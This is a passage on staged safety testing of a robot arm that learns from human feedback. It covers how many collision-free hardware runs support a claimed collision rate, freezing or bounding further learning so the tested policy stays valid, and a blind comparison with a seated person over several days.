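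The third stage needs more runs than researchers usually do. If the arm touches nothing in 20 runs, the true collision rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. To show that it is below 1%, the experimenter needs about 300 runs without a collision. At 22 seconds each, that is a little under two hours of movement, plus the time to put the can back. The experimenter can put a foam hand on the table to check whether the arm passes over where the colleague's hands would be. The runs should include the arrangements that the claim covers, including those where the bottle blocks most of the table.

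The results of these runs apply only to the policy that the experimenter tested. If the arm keeps learning from the person at the fourth stage, its policy changes, and nobody has tested the new one. The simplest solution is to freeze the policy before the person sits down, but this also rules out a closed loop. Alternatively, the experimenter can limit what the arm may still learn. If feedback can only change the width of the detour between 10 and 25 centimetres, the hardware tests can cover both ends of that range and several widths in between. A separate limit on speed and force, which learning cannot change, should apply throughout.

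At the fourth stage, the person sits in their usual place and compares the learned policy with the baseline, in random order and without knowing which is which. They can also say how much room they want, and the experimenter compares this with the answer they gave at the screen. If people who were content with 12 centimetres on a screen ask for 20 beside the arm, the feedback from the second stage taught the arm too small a margin. The experimenter then has to collect feedback at the real table and repeat the hardware runs with the new policy before anyone sits beside the arm again. Because people get used to a robot, the comparison should also be run on more than one day.
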